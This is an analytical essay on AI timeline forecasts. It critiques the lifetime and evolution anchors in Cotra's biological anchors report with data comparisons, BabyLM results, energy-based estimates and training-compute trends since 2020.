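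Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues wrote in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child. The gap is wider for current models. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 12 trillion words, which is 120,000 times a child's 100 million. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was trained on about twice as many. Developers chose these amounts, which may be far more than a model needs just to learn grammar.

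The gap is similar for games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games of Go against itself in one training run, a figure Carlsmith cites to show how much a system is run during training. A person who played ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many.

The child's and the model's totals of compute are similar because the child had far fewer words but did far more computation for each one. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, a child has used about 4 × 10^23 FLOP by age 13, when a person might have encountered 100 million words, according to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*. That is about 4 × 10^15 FLOP per word. Kimi K2 used about 2.5 × 10^11 FLOP per word in its main phase of training. The child therefore had about 120,000 times fewer words than the model and did about 16,000 times more computation per word, which puts their totals within a factor of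 ten of each other.

One may object that a child's brain isn't only processing words. It also receives sights, sounds and touch, and Zador suggests that nature may have found a powerful way to learn from all this unlabelled input. Vision alone makes an enormous difference to the count. If each of the million or so nerve fibres from each eye carries about 10 bits per second, and a child is awake for 12 hours a day, then five years of vision comes to

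2 × 10^6 fibres × 10 bits/s × (8 × 10^7 s) ≈ 1.6 × 10^15 bits,

or about 200 terabytes. The other figures below assume six bytes per word and four per token.

| Learner | Words or tokens | Approximate data |
|---|---|---|
| Child to age five, words only | 50 million words | 300 megabytes |
| Child to age five, with vision | – | 200 terabytes |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens | 60 terabytes |
| DeepSeek-V4, larger model | 33 trillion tokens | 130 terabytes |

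If only words are counted, a child gets about 200,000 times less data than Kimi K2. If vision is included, the child gets three times as much as the model. Neither count is obviously right. Most of what reaches the eye is nearly the same as what reached it a moment before, and if 99 percent of it is redundant, the child gets 30 times less data than the model. A terabyte of text also contains far more of the results of human thinking than a terabyte of everyday visual input. Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so vision can't be the main reason that children need so few words.

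Zador doubts that better learning from sensory data could be the whole explanation, because many animals function well after 10^6 seconds of life (about 12 days) or less, before they have had time to see much. Part of a child's apparent efficiency with data may therefore come from its genome, which reflects data that its ancestors already used.

### Models trained on a child's words

Since 2023, researchers have competed each year in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. The organisers supply text that includes conversations with children, children's stories, film subtitles and Simple English Wikipedia, but entrants may use their own. If models trained on this much text did as well as people, the difference in data between children and AI models would seem to come from developers' choices rather than from a difference between brains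 and machines.

The most common test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 0.5. Individual people score about 0.9. In the review by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 0.81 after training on 10 million words and 0.86 after 100 million, which is surprisingly close to the human score. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on this test to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

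The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider hardest to learn from examples. A standard GPT-2 design trained on 10 million words scored 0.65 on a test of these constructions. Even with 50 million words, it hardly beat guessing on how to form questions, while children can ask simple questions by age two. According to Charpentier and colleagues, models trained on 100 million words also fell well short of children at understanding what speakers imply. They also couldn't reliably learn a task from examples in a prompt, an ability that seems to appear in language models only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

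The comparison also favors the models more than it appears to. Most of them train on the same text several times, whereas a child hears a sentence once. The first two rounds set no limit on repetition, and since 2025 entrants in the 100-million-word track have been allowed a billion words in total, or ten passes. The model that scored 0.86 got only about 10 percent of its training text from speech to children. A third came from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by another language model, which was itself trained on far more text than any child hears.

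Bazin and colleagues found no consistent sign that language models benefit from the kind of language children hear, though one would expect them to if they learned as children do. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words did equally well on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Putting the text in order of difficulty, as parents roughly do, hasn't reliably helped either. Bazin and colleagues conclude that children and language models learn in different ways, but they add that the results don't prove people need inborn grammar.

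Adding images to the training data has given disappointing results so far. In 2025 the competition received one entry that learned from both text and images. It did worse than the organisers' own image models, which did worse than the best models trained on text alone. The organisers think the way they supplied the images may partly explain this. Captioned photographs are also a poor substitute for a parent showing a child an object.

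However, *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language* reports that models can predict people's brain responses to language even when their training is limited to an amount realistic for a child. This suggests that models and people learn to represent some of the same features of language, though they may learn to do so in different ways.

In 2025, new BabyLM entries beat the previous year's winning design when trained on 10 million words, but not on 100 million, as measured by an average score for language skills and similarity to human behaviour. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, kept the same word limits for the fourth round and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

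BabyLM models train on about as many words as a child hears, but with far less computation than a child's brain performs. The organisers' version of the 2024 winner had about 120 million parameters and processed about 1.6 billion tokens over ten passes. Its training took roughly 10^18 FLOP, several hundred thousand times less than a brain performs by age 13. Extra compute didn't clearly help in the 2025 text-only tracks, but the entries covered only compute levels far below a child's. To use as much compute as a child within the competition's limit on passes through the data, a model would need about 40 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Kimi K2. Such a model might memorise its 100 million words, or it might learn from them as well as a child does. The lifetime anchor assumes something close to the second outcome, which no BabyLM entry has tested.

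## Whether evolution can be counted as a training run

Counting only the computation a brain does during childhood leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Cotra's evolution anchor includes that search by counting the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, which she put at 10^41 FLOP. She assumed that developers' methods would be about as efficient as natural selection, so she used the same figure to estimate the compute they would need.

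### Adding up the nervous systems

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation in full. It multiplies three rough guesses:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals alive at a time × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP.

The first animals with neurons probably lived about 600 million years ago, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded to 10^16. She based her population figure on nematodes, tiny roundworms of which 10^20 to 10^22 are alive today. At 10^4 FLOP/s each, 10^21 nematodes perform 10^25 FLOP/s. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform almost as much, but humans were rare or absent for nearly all of those 600 million years, while tiny animals were probably always abundant, so Cotra treated the average ancestor as a worm.

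She assumed the figure of 10^4 FLOP/s per worm rather than deriving it. It can be checked against the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 5,000 synapses according to the roboticist Alan Winfield, in *Estimating the Energy Cost of (Artificial) Evolution*. With the firing rates and FLOP per synaptic event that Carlsmith used for humans, one worm performs

5,000 × (0.1 to 1) × (1 to 100) = 500 to 500,000 FLOP/s.

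Cotra's figure is near the middle of that range. But a Hodgkin–Huxley model of the same worm needs about 4 × 10^8 FLOP/s, which would raise the total to 4 × 10^45 FLOP. The computation per animal is therefore the least certain of the three factors. Today's population is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and nobody knows how many worms there were 500 million years ago.

Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had counted neurons instead. They started from 10^19 insects, gave each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so a billion years of this comes to

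10^25 neurons × 1,000 FLOP/s × (3 × 10^16 seconds) = 3 × 10^44 FLOP.

That is 3,000 times Cotra's total. They meant their neuron count to be high, but the choice of model affects the total much more. Hodgkin–Huxley neurons would bring it to about 4 × 10^47 FLOP, and neurons with detailed dendrites to as much as 4 × 10^51. Models that represent whole groups of neurons would still need 3 × 10^41 or more. (Shulman and Bostrom say a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to finish in a year, but their inputs imply 10^34 at the lower end.) So Cotra's 10^41 FLOP isn't an especially cautious figure, even for the nervous systems alone.

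### The world around the animals

Sempere accepted Cotra's count of neurons for the sake of argument, but objected that it leaves out the animals' environment. A neuron's activity depends on what the animal sees and touches, so a program that reran evolution would have to simulate the environment too. Even AlphaGo needed a simulated Go board as well as a network. Sempere couldn't say how large a world evolution would need, and his examples range from the video game *Minecraft*, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

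In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt (2024) estimate that running the hardware for *Minecraft* for a billion years would take about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hardware for one existing model of the global atmosphere about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible next to 10^41 FLOP, but they cover only a single game or a single coarse atmosphere, shared by 10^21 animals. If each animal needed its own copy of *Minecraft*, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

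Suppose instead that the environment gets as much computation as the nervous systems, which only doubles the total. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten metres on a side would have four times the computing power that *Minecraft* needs. That seems generous for a landscape with a few large animals, but Cotra's population also includes two million worms per square metre, which leaves 10^4 FLOP/s to simulate each worm's surroundings.

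One reply is that simulated evolution doesn't need a realistic world. Shulman and Bostrom think the best environment for evolving intelligence is more likely to be an artificial one, designed to reward abstract reasoning instead of fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. AI programs already learn from simple games and symbolic mathematics, and a well-designed test might measure an animal's competence with far less computation than simulating its whole life. Cotra also expected the environment to take less computation than the model, though she wasn't confident. Text and images take almost no computation to supply, and the game-playing programs of the time used roughly as much computation as the games themselves.

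Winfield is more pessimistic, because animals evolved in response to one another. He expects that evolving anything much more complex than today's simulated creatures will require simulating whole ecosystems. He cites an experiment that used 100 years of processor time to evolve virtual creatures whose only task was to move efficiently across ridged ice.

Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to define the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, and gave up. They had also come to think that an answer would defeat the purpose of the evolution anchor, which is attractive because evolution did produce us. A small, carefully designed world might work too, but that is a guess about engineering that the history of life can't confirm.

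Cotra gave this anchor only 10 percent of the weight, so even a large error in it would hardly move her median date. But Sempere valued the anchor as an upper limit. He thought that literally rerunning evolution would very probably produce something as intelligent as a human, which made the figure persuasive even to people who doubted the rest of the forecast. His objection still undermines that upper limit, however little weight the anchor has in the forecast.

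### Counting the whole Earth

Some people have tried to avoid the problem by estimating all the computation the Earth could have performed, in neurons or elsewhere. Ege Erdil's *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* uses energy to estimate this at about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt describe the steps.

1. The Earth receives about 4 × 10^24 joules of usable energy from the sun each year. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of empty space, the Landauer limit would allow that energy to erase about 10^47 bits.
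2. The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which removes two orders of magnitude.
3. Each FLOP probably took 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two or three.
4. Real physical systems use far more energy than the limit, which removes four or five.
5. Most of the energy did nothing for evolution, which removes two or three.

Together these corrections leave 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP per year. Erdil used 10^36, which gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The energy supply is well known, but the last three corrections are judgements.

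An energy budget limits how much computation could have taken place on Earth, but not how much a computer would need to simulate what took place, because imitating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself.

*Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, by a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose, takes simulation as the starting point. In one lifetime, learning changes the brain, so it makes sense to count what the brain does. In evolution, DNA changes, and a neuron affects which DNA survives in the same way as a heart, a gut or the weather does. The post therefore proposes simulating everything at the level of molecules and allows one FLOP per second for each atom:

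10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60 FLOP.

The post gives 10^70, but its factors multiply to 10^60, as Ahuja and Schmidt also noticed. One FLOP per second is much too low for an atom, as the blogger admits. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond, or 10^15 steps per simulated second, so even one FLOP per step would raise the total to 10^75.

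Nobody has shown that evolution depends on detail this fine, and most of the atoms in a rock make no difference to which animals survive. The argument about DNA is still good. Counting only neurons is a natural way to estimate the computation in a childhood, but doing the same for evolution needs a justification, which Cotra's calculation doesn't include.

It is just as unclear which animals to count. Winfield estimated upper and lower bounds on the energy that went into evolving humans. His upper bound is all the energy that photosynthesis has captured since it began, about 5.7 × 10^12 exajoules (an exajoule is 10^18 joules). His lower bound is the energy used by our direct ancestors and their breeding populations, about 8,000 exajoules. The bounds differ by a factor of 700 million. The lower one omits the plants and insects that our ancestors depended on for food, and Winfield doubts that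 anyone can ever work out how much of the Earth's life was necessary.

Cotra's sum changes about as much if it covers only our own line. Winfield guessed a population of 1,000 for our ancestors over the last 6 million years. Even if all of them had modern human brains, they would have performed only

1,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × (1.9 × 10^14 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

### Only lucky planets have observers

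All these totals depend on the assumption that a second Earth, given the same amount of computation, would probably produce intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom explain why our existence is poor evidence for this. Whether most planets with life eventually produce something like humans or only one in 10^1000 does, everyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve lives on a planet where it did. This source of bias is called an observation selection effect.

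If evolution usually fails to produce intelligence, one planet's computation isn't enough to expect success. As Erdil put it, one should divide the total by the chance that evolution works, which nobody knows. In an infinite universe, intelligence would appear somewhere however small the chance was.

How worrying this is depends partly on an unsettled question in philosophy. Some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, a rule that favours hypotheses under which more observers exist. Intelligence that evolves easily produces more observers, so the rule supports easy evolution with almost no need for fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that some people will find that objectionable. Under the main alternatives, the evolutionary record has to be examined. They found that it rules out many specific versions of the idea that intelligence is extremely hard to evolve, but is compatible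 with the idea in general.

Octopuses, crows and elephants all became fairly intelligent, though their last common ancestor was something like a flatworm. This suggests that intelligence may not need much luck to evolve. In slides on the same subject, Shulman lists three explanations. Human-level intelligence may evolve easily once there are nervous systems. The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to ours may have been very unlikely. Or the flatworm-like ancestor may have had an unusually extensible brain, in which case the luck would have come before these lineages split.

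Erdil used the timing of evolution to argue against the idea that the last step, from apes to humans, was unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson has a model in which intelligence requires several hard steps, each of which would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, the steps are evenly spaced on average, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. The Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years more, so its hard steps should be about that far apart. But apes became humans in only a few million years. If that was a hard step, there must have been around 100 hard steps, which doesn't fit the very long wait between single-celled and multicellular life.

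The same model gives a size for the correction. With N hard steps, a planet's chance of success grows as the Nth power of the time available. Erdil took from Hanson a chance of about one in 10^20 per planet. To make success likely on a single planet, evolution would have to run longer by a factor m, where

m^N = 10^20, so m = 10^(20/N).

One hard step would give a correction factor of 10^20, three would give about 5 million, six about 2,000, and ten 100. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, Hanson considers 3 to 12 steps plausible, and Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which is close to the three-step case.

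This is a clever way to limit a quantity that seemed to have no limit, but it relies on Hanson's model and on an estimate of how common civilisations are. It may also correct for luck that AI developers don't have to repeat, since they start with artificial neurons and would skip that luck if it came before the first neurons.

### How wasteful was natural selection?

The objections so far raise the total. Leaving out natural selection's inefficiencies, which a developer wouldn't have to copy, would lower it, and Shulman and Bostrom think this could matter more than anything else in the calculation. Intelligence is only one of many traits that help an animal reproduce, and it often isn't worth having, because a large brain uses a lot of energy and takes a long time to mature. Much of natural selection went into other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations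 that are always fatal keep appearing. A population can also get stuck with a design that no small change improves, whereas an engineer would notice and try something else.

Cotra made similar points about her own figure. The number of worms depends on the food supply, and no one chose it to save computation. Whether an animal reproduces is also a very noisy measure of how good its brain is, and developers could design a less noisy test.

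It is hard to say how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". Large savings would be needed because, in their view, a century of steady hardware progress would not be enough to match evolution's computation directly.

Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, argues that gradient descent is much more efficient than evolutionary methods, and that developers can use human knowledge to skip large parts of evolution. In a network with a billion parameters, finding each parameter's effect by trial would require changing them one at a time and running the network a billion times. Gradient descent gets all billion derivatives from a backward pass, which takes about as much computation as two more runs. Hobbhahn cut the evolution anchor's weight from 10 percent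 to 3, but didn't propose a lower FLOP figure.

Cotra's total also includes all the computation used for learning within each lifetime, although genes pass on none of what an animal learned and natural selection depends only on how many offspring survive. Over a human generation of 20 years, this learning takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP per person, which Pope estimates is spread over 1.2 billion learning updates.

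Ahuja and Schmidt found it especially hard to accept a comparison between GPT-4's training and about two seconds of evolution. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which Cotra's ancestral population would have performed in that time. Two seconds of worm activity plainly accomplish much less than GPT-4's training did, which is good evidence that a FLOP in one process is not worth the same as a FLOP in the other. But some of GPT-4's advantage came from its training text, which people wrote with brains that evolution had already produced. The 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP don't include any of that work.

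### A lower estimate from sunlight

After collecting these criticisms, Ahuja and Schmidt proposed an estimate of their own, 2 × 10^40 FLOP. They kept Erdil's idea of starting from sunlight but replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human body. *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, their spreadsheet, gives the formula as

FLOP = energy received by the Earth ÷ energy a human uses per FLOP.

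A person uses roughly 100 watts of food energy. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, the body gets about 10^13 FLOP from each joule. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight does less computing than that, since the atmosphere reflects or absorbs about half of it, so treating all sunlight as if it powered human bodies should give an upper bound. They used the brain's 20 watts instead of the whole body's 100 and got 6 × 10^40.

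The arithmetic needs another correction to reach their result of 2 × 10^40 FLOP. A billion years of sunlight is about 4 × 10^33 joules, which at 10^13 FLOP per joule gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP, about two million times as much. Their written explanation doesn't account for the difference. A large reduction would be reasonable, because by Winfield's figures land plants capture less than a thousandth of the energy in sunlight, and only a little of that reaches an animal's brain. But the result depends on the size of the reduction, so it is only as reliable as the justification for that size.

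The assumption about efficiency may also be wrong. The Santa Fe Institute notes that the biosphere as a whole gets orders of magnitude more computation from each joule of sunlight than supercomputers do. If the chemistry inside cells counts as computation, a human body may not be more efficient than average. If only neurons count, the method measures the same thing as Cotra's and depends on the same uncertain figure for the brain, so its close agreement with 10^41 isn't strong confirmation of that estimate.

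Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as an unpolished draft and warned that converting sunlight into FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed. Their best guess with the human-body method, as opposed to their upper bound, was about 2 × 10^37 FLOP.

### A ceiling on what?

Erdil's 10^45 FLOP is a fairly good upper bound on the computation that animals' neurons have performed, if one accepts his corrections and a simple model of the neuron. Cotra estimates the same quantity at 10^41 FLOP, and other reasonable assumptions give higher figures. The molecular figure of 10^60 FLOP is too low for the simulation it describes.

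Forecasters need a ceiling on something else, which is the compute that would let developers produce a human-level machine by repeating evolution's search. If the environment adds e orders of magnitude to Cotra's total, bad luck adds s, and avoiding natural selection's waste saves w, the requirement is

10^(41 + e + s − w) FLOP.

So 10^41 is a ceiling only if w is at least as large as e + s. Suppose the environment doubles the total and luck adds the full six orders of magnitude. If developers save five orders of magnitude, they need about 2 × 10^42 FLOP, which is above the supposed ceiling. If they save ten, they need 2 × 10^37. If they save 25, they need 2 × 10^22, which is less than Moonshot AI used to train Kimi K2. Engineers with gradient descent and a large amount of human text can probably save more than six orders of magnitude, but the evidence for that comes from machine learning,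 not from the history of life.

Evolution also searched a different set of designs from the one Cotra's hypothesis covers. Her figures are for the AI methods of 2020, while natural selection's designs included brains with elaborate feedback loops and wiring that changes throughout life. According to Ahuja and Schmidt's summary of her review of the report, Jennifer Lin thinks evolution's set is much larger than the one AI researchers search, and that nobody yet knows how to specify it. The fact that evolution found the human brain among its designs doesn't show that the networks of 2020 could match one, even with 10^41 FLOP.

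An error of a few orders of magnitude matters a great deal to the argument from the evolution anchor that transformative AI will arrive this century. According to *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines*, the anchor alone reaches a 50 percent chance only around 2090. By then, the improvements in methods and hardware prices that Cotra assumed have ended, and affordable compute grows only as fast as the economy, about 3 percent a year. At that rate, each further order of magnitude takes about 78 years, so Erdil's six would take more than 460 years.

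## What AI development since 2020 shows

The argument from evolution is about the end of this century, but part of Cotra's forecast can already be tested. Training runs have grown several thousandfold since 2020, enough to begin to assess whether the biological figures helped predict how much compute developers would need.

### Training runs so far

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10^23 FLOP, according to Astral Codex Ten. Google's PaLM followed in April 2022. It had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. As of 2026, Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run known to Epoch AI.

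| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a childhood (10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 10^23 | 0.1 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 500 |

Developers had passed the uncorrected lifetime figure by spring 2022. No known training run has reached either of Cotra's corrected figures, 10^27 and 10^28. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a run would pass 10^28 around mid-2027.

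The models of 2022 fell far short of people, although they should have matched them if a childhood's computation were enough by itself. In July 2024, METR, which tests what AI models can do, found that the leading models still did only about as well at software and research tasks as a good researcher given 30 minutes. By February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described models as doing tasks that take people hours and as close to doing tasks that take a full day. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that an AI model had built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. Yet no model has made the world economy grow ten times faster, which was Cotra's test for transformative AI.

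Raw compute has also been a poor guide to which models are best. The Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, often far less. Some of these models advanced the state of the art with under a fifth of Grok 4's compute. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

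Some outside estimates of training compute can't be used to check how well compute predicts test scores, because Epoch AI infers them from test scores.

### Converting to the methods of 2020

Cotra's medians assume the methods of 2020, and a FLOP achieves more now than it did then. Forecasters allow for this with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic gain,

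where the gain is how many times less compute current methods need for the same result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold a year. At threefold a year, the gain from mid-2020 to the end of 2026 is about 1,300. A 10^26 FLOP run is then worth about 10^29 FLOP in Cotra's terms, and one the size of Grok 4's about 6 × 10^29.

That is above the lifetime median of 10^28 and below the short-horizon median of 10^31. Cotra gave the lifetime hypothesis only 5 percent, so the absence of transformative AI so far is unsurprising on her view. The record to date is mainly evidence against the view that 10^24 would be enough.

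The conversion is shaky, though. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, examines the least compute needed to match an earlier model's ability. That amount fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements made after the main phase of training. If that rate also applied at the frontier for those two years, the second figure above would rise to between 2 × 10^31 and 2 × 10^32, well past the short-horizon median. This likely overstates the gain at the frontier, because matching an ability is probably easier than reaching it first.

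Cotra's estimate of model size, the part of her forecast that depends most directly on the brain, looks less accurate. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters for each token, which takes 9 × 10^11 FLOP. A subjective second of text is about five tokens, so such a model performs about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP per subjective second. Cotra expected a transformative model to need 10^16, over 2,000 times as much.

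If a model this small were transformative, her formula would cut the training requirement about a millionfold. Nobody knows whether it could be. Current models partly make up for their size by writing out thousands of tokens of reasoning, which a comparison per subjective second leaves out. But they already do hours of skilled work at a computing speed about 200 times below the usual estimate for the brain.

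### Why the date came out too late

In a retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander judges most of Cotra's report favorably. He had found it unintuitive that progress would come from steadily adding effective compute, but thinks it did. He also thinks the anchors "match nicely" with how far AI has come since 2020 and how far it still seems to have to go. The remaining distance is his impression, so it is weak evidence for any particular anchor.

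Alexander attributes the late date to Cotra's underestimate of growth in effective compute. By his account, Cotra expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, because developers had 3.6 times more compute each year and used it 3.0 times more efficiently. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra estimated at roughly 30 percent a year instead of 200 percent.

Cotra had written that she spent less time estimating how fast compute requirements would fall than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can work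 directly on a narrow test, but nobody could yet measure progress toward a transformative model.

Her adjustment was only part of the problem, because even the unadjusted rate, a halving every 16 months (1.7-fold a year), would have given a gain of about 23-fold over six years. Her adjusted rate of 30 percent a year gives about 5-fold, and threefold growth a year gives about 730-fold.

Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become easy, with few savings left to find, while the most advanced models still had much room to improve. The savings also depend on model size. Replacing LSTMs, an older kind of language network, with transformers saves much more compute in large models than in small ones, so a test on small models misses most of the benefit. Yudkowsky had warned in 2021 that a halving rule taken from old results might not hold for new ones, and that rule turned out to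 be the least accurate input.

### The growth figures at their source

Alexander's growth rates come from John Crox's 2025 review of a model by Tom Davidson. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI systems that speed up AI research. Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data.

His review puts actual growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year and growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold, a bigger gap than the one between Alexander's figures of 10.7 and 3.6. The difference in actual growth hardly matters, but the difference in the model's forecast does. Alexander also gives 3.6 as the growth in physical compute alone, so he may have used that number for the forecast by mistake.

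One way to check is to start from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in mid-2020 and see when constant growth would reach each of Cotra's medians.

| Hypothesis | Median (FLOP) | At 2.5-fold a year | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 2033 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 2040 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 2049 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2058 | 2047 | 2035 |
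| Evolution | 10^41 | 2065 | 2052 | 2037 |

The medium-horizon median is close to the middle of Cotra's whole distribution. Growth of 2.5-fold a year reaches it in 2049, about when she expected transformative AI, while 3.6-fold reaches it eight years too soon. Cotra assumed spending would rise quickly until 2025 and slowly afterwards, so a constant rate is only an average, but 2.5-fold fits her forecast better than 3.6-fold.

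With Crox's figures, algorithmic progress is no longer the main source of error, because physical compute contributed about as much. Going from 2.5 to 12 is a factor of 4.8. Better algorithms account for a factor of about 2.3 (3.0 divided by 1.3), and physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1. Cotra and Davidson had both ignored the trend toward longer training runs, which Epoch AI credits with about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

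In Crox's review of Davidson's model, using Epoch AI's growth rates moved full automation of the economy from about 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached a date of around 2030 only by also lowering the compute required from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2 × 10^32. Alexander doesn't mention this second change when he writes that the model predicts AGI in 2030 once it has Epoch AI's numbers.

Davidson had taken the higher figure mostly from Cotra's anchors. Crox got the lower one by assuming that the models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research, and then using Davidson's estimate that going from 1 percent automation to 100 percent would take a million times more effective compute. Biology still had a small part in that estimate, because one of the several considerations behind it was how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

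The compute requirement that gives a date around 2030 is 5,000 times lower than the one derived from biology, and it starts from a guess about what existing AI can do. This is a problem for the claim that the anchors fitted well.

### Why the extreme anchors hardly matter

Alexander also reports that removing every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes Cotra's date. This is because removing equal weight from both sides of the median doesn't move it, and Cotra gives a combined 35 percent to the hypotheses below the medium horizon and 35 percent to those above it, counting the 10 percent for "none of these".

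Fast growth makes the choice of anchor matter even less. The short- and long-horizon medians differ by a factor of ten million. Growth of 10.7-fold a year would cover that gap in about seven years, compared with about 18 years at 2.5-fold.

Alexander can't tell whether the model worked as intended or Cotra was lucky. The stability he describes depends on a balance set by her subjective weights, so it protects against only one kind of mistake. It also doesn't protect against errors that all the anchors share. If the estimate of the brain's speed were a thousand times too high, correcting it would lower all the horizon medians by more than five orders of magnitude and bring the date forward by about five years, even at the faster growth rate.

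The estimates can't be properly tested until transformative AI arrives. If it arrived at the end of 2027, effective compute would be about 5 × 10^30 FLOP at Alexander's growth rate, which is close to the short-horizon median and about 6,000 times lower than the medium-horizon median. If it arrived in 2031, the medium-horizon estimate would look remarkably accurate.

Cotra's horizon measures how long developers must wait for feedback, but Alexander treats it as the length of task a model can do. He thinks the short horizon is already ruled out, since models can do tasks that take seconds and we still don't have AGI. By the threefold estimate of algorithmic progress, however, nobody has yet trained a model with the compute that Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis requires.

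### Was Yudkowsky right?

Yudkowsky draws a very different conclusion from the same record. In the discussion of his December 2025 post about Open Philanthropy, he wrote that his 2021 critique "stands out as clearly correct in retrospect".

Cotra's median of 2050 now looks much too late, as Yudkowsky argued. Alexander credits him with a good argument for expecting this. If deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so AGI should come sooner whether or not deep learning worked.

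Yudkowsky's predictions of how it would happen were less accurate. He expected GPT-style scaling to level off not far beyond GPT-3. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would still take surprisingly long.

The losses of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have kept falling instead of levelling off. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, following a similar release by OpenAI. Kaplan's measure is taken after the main phase of training on text and before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning can't be the reason for the fall. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss still, according to 机器之心.

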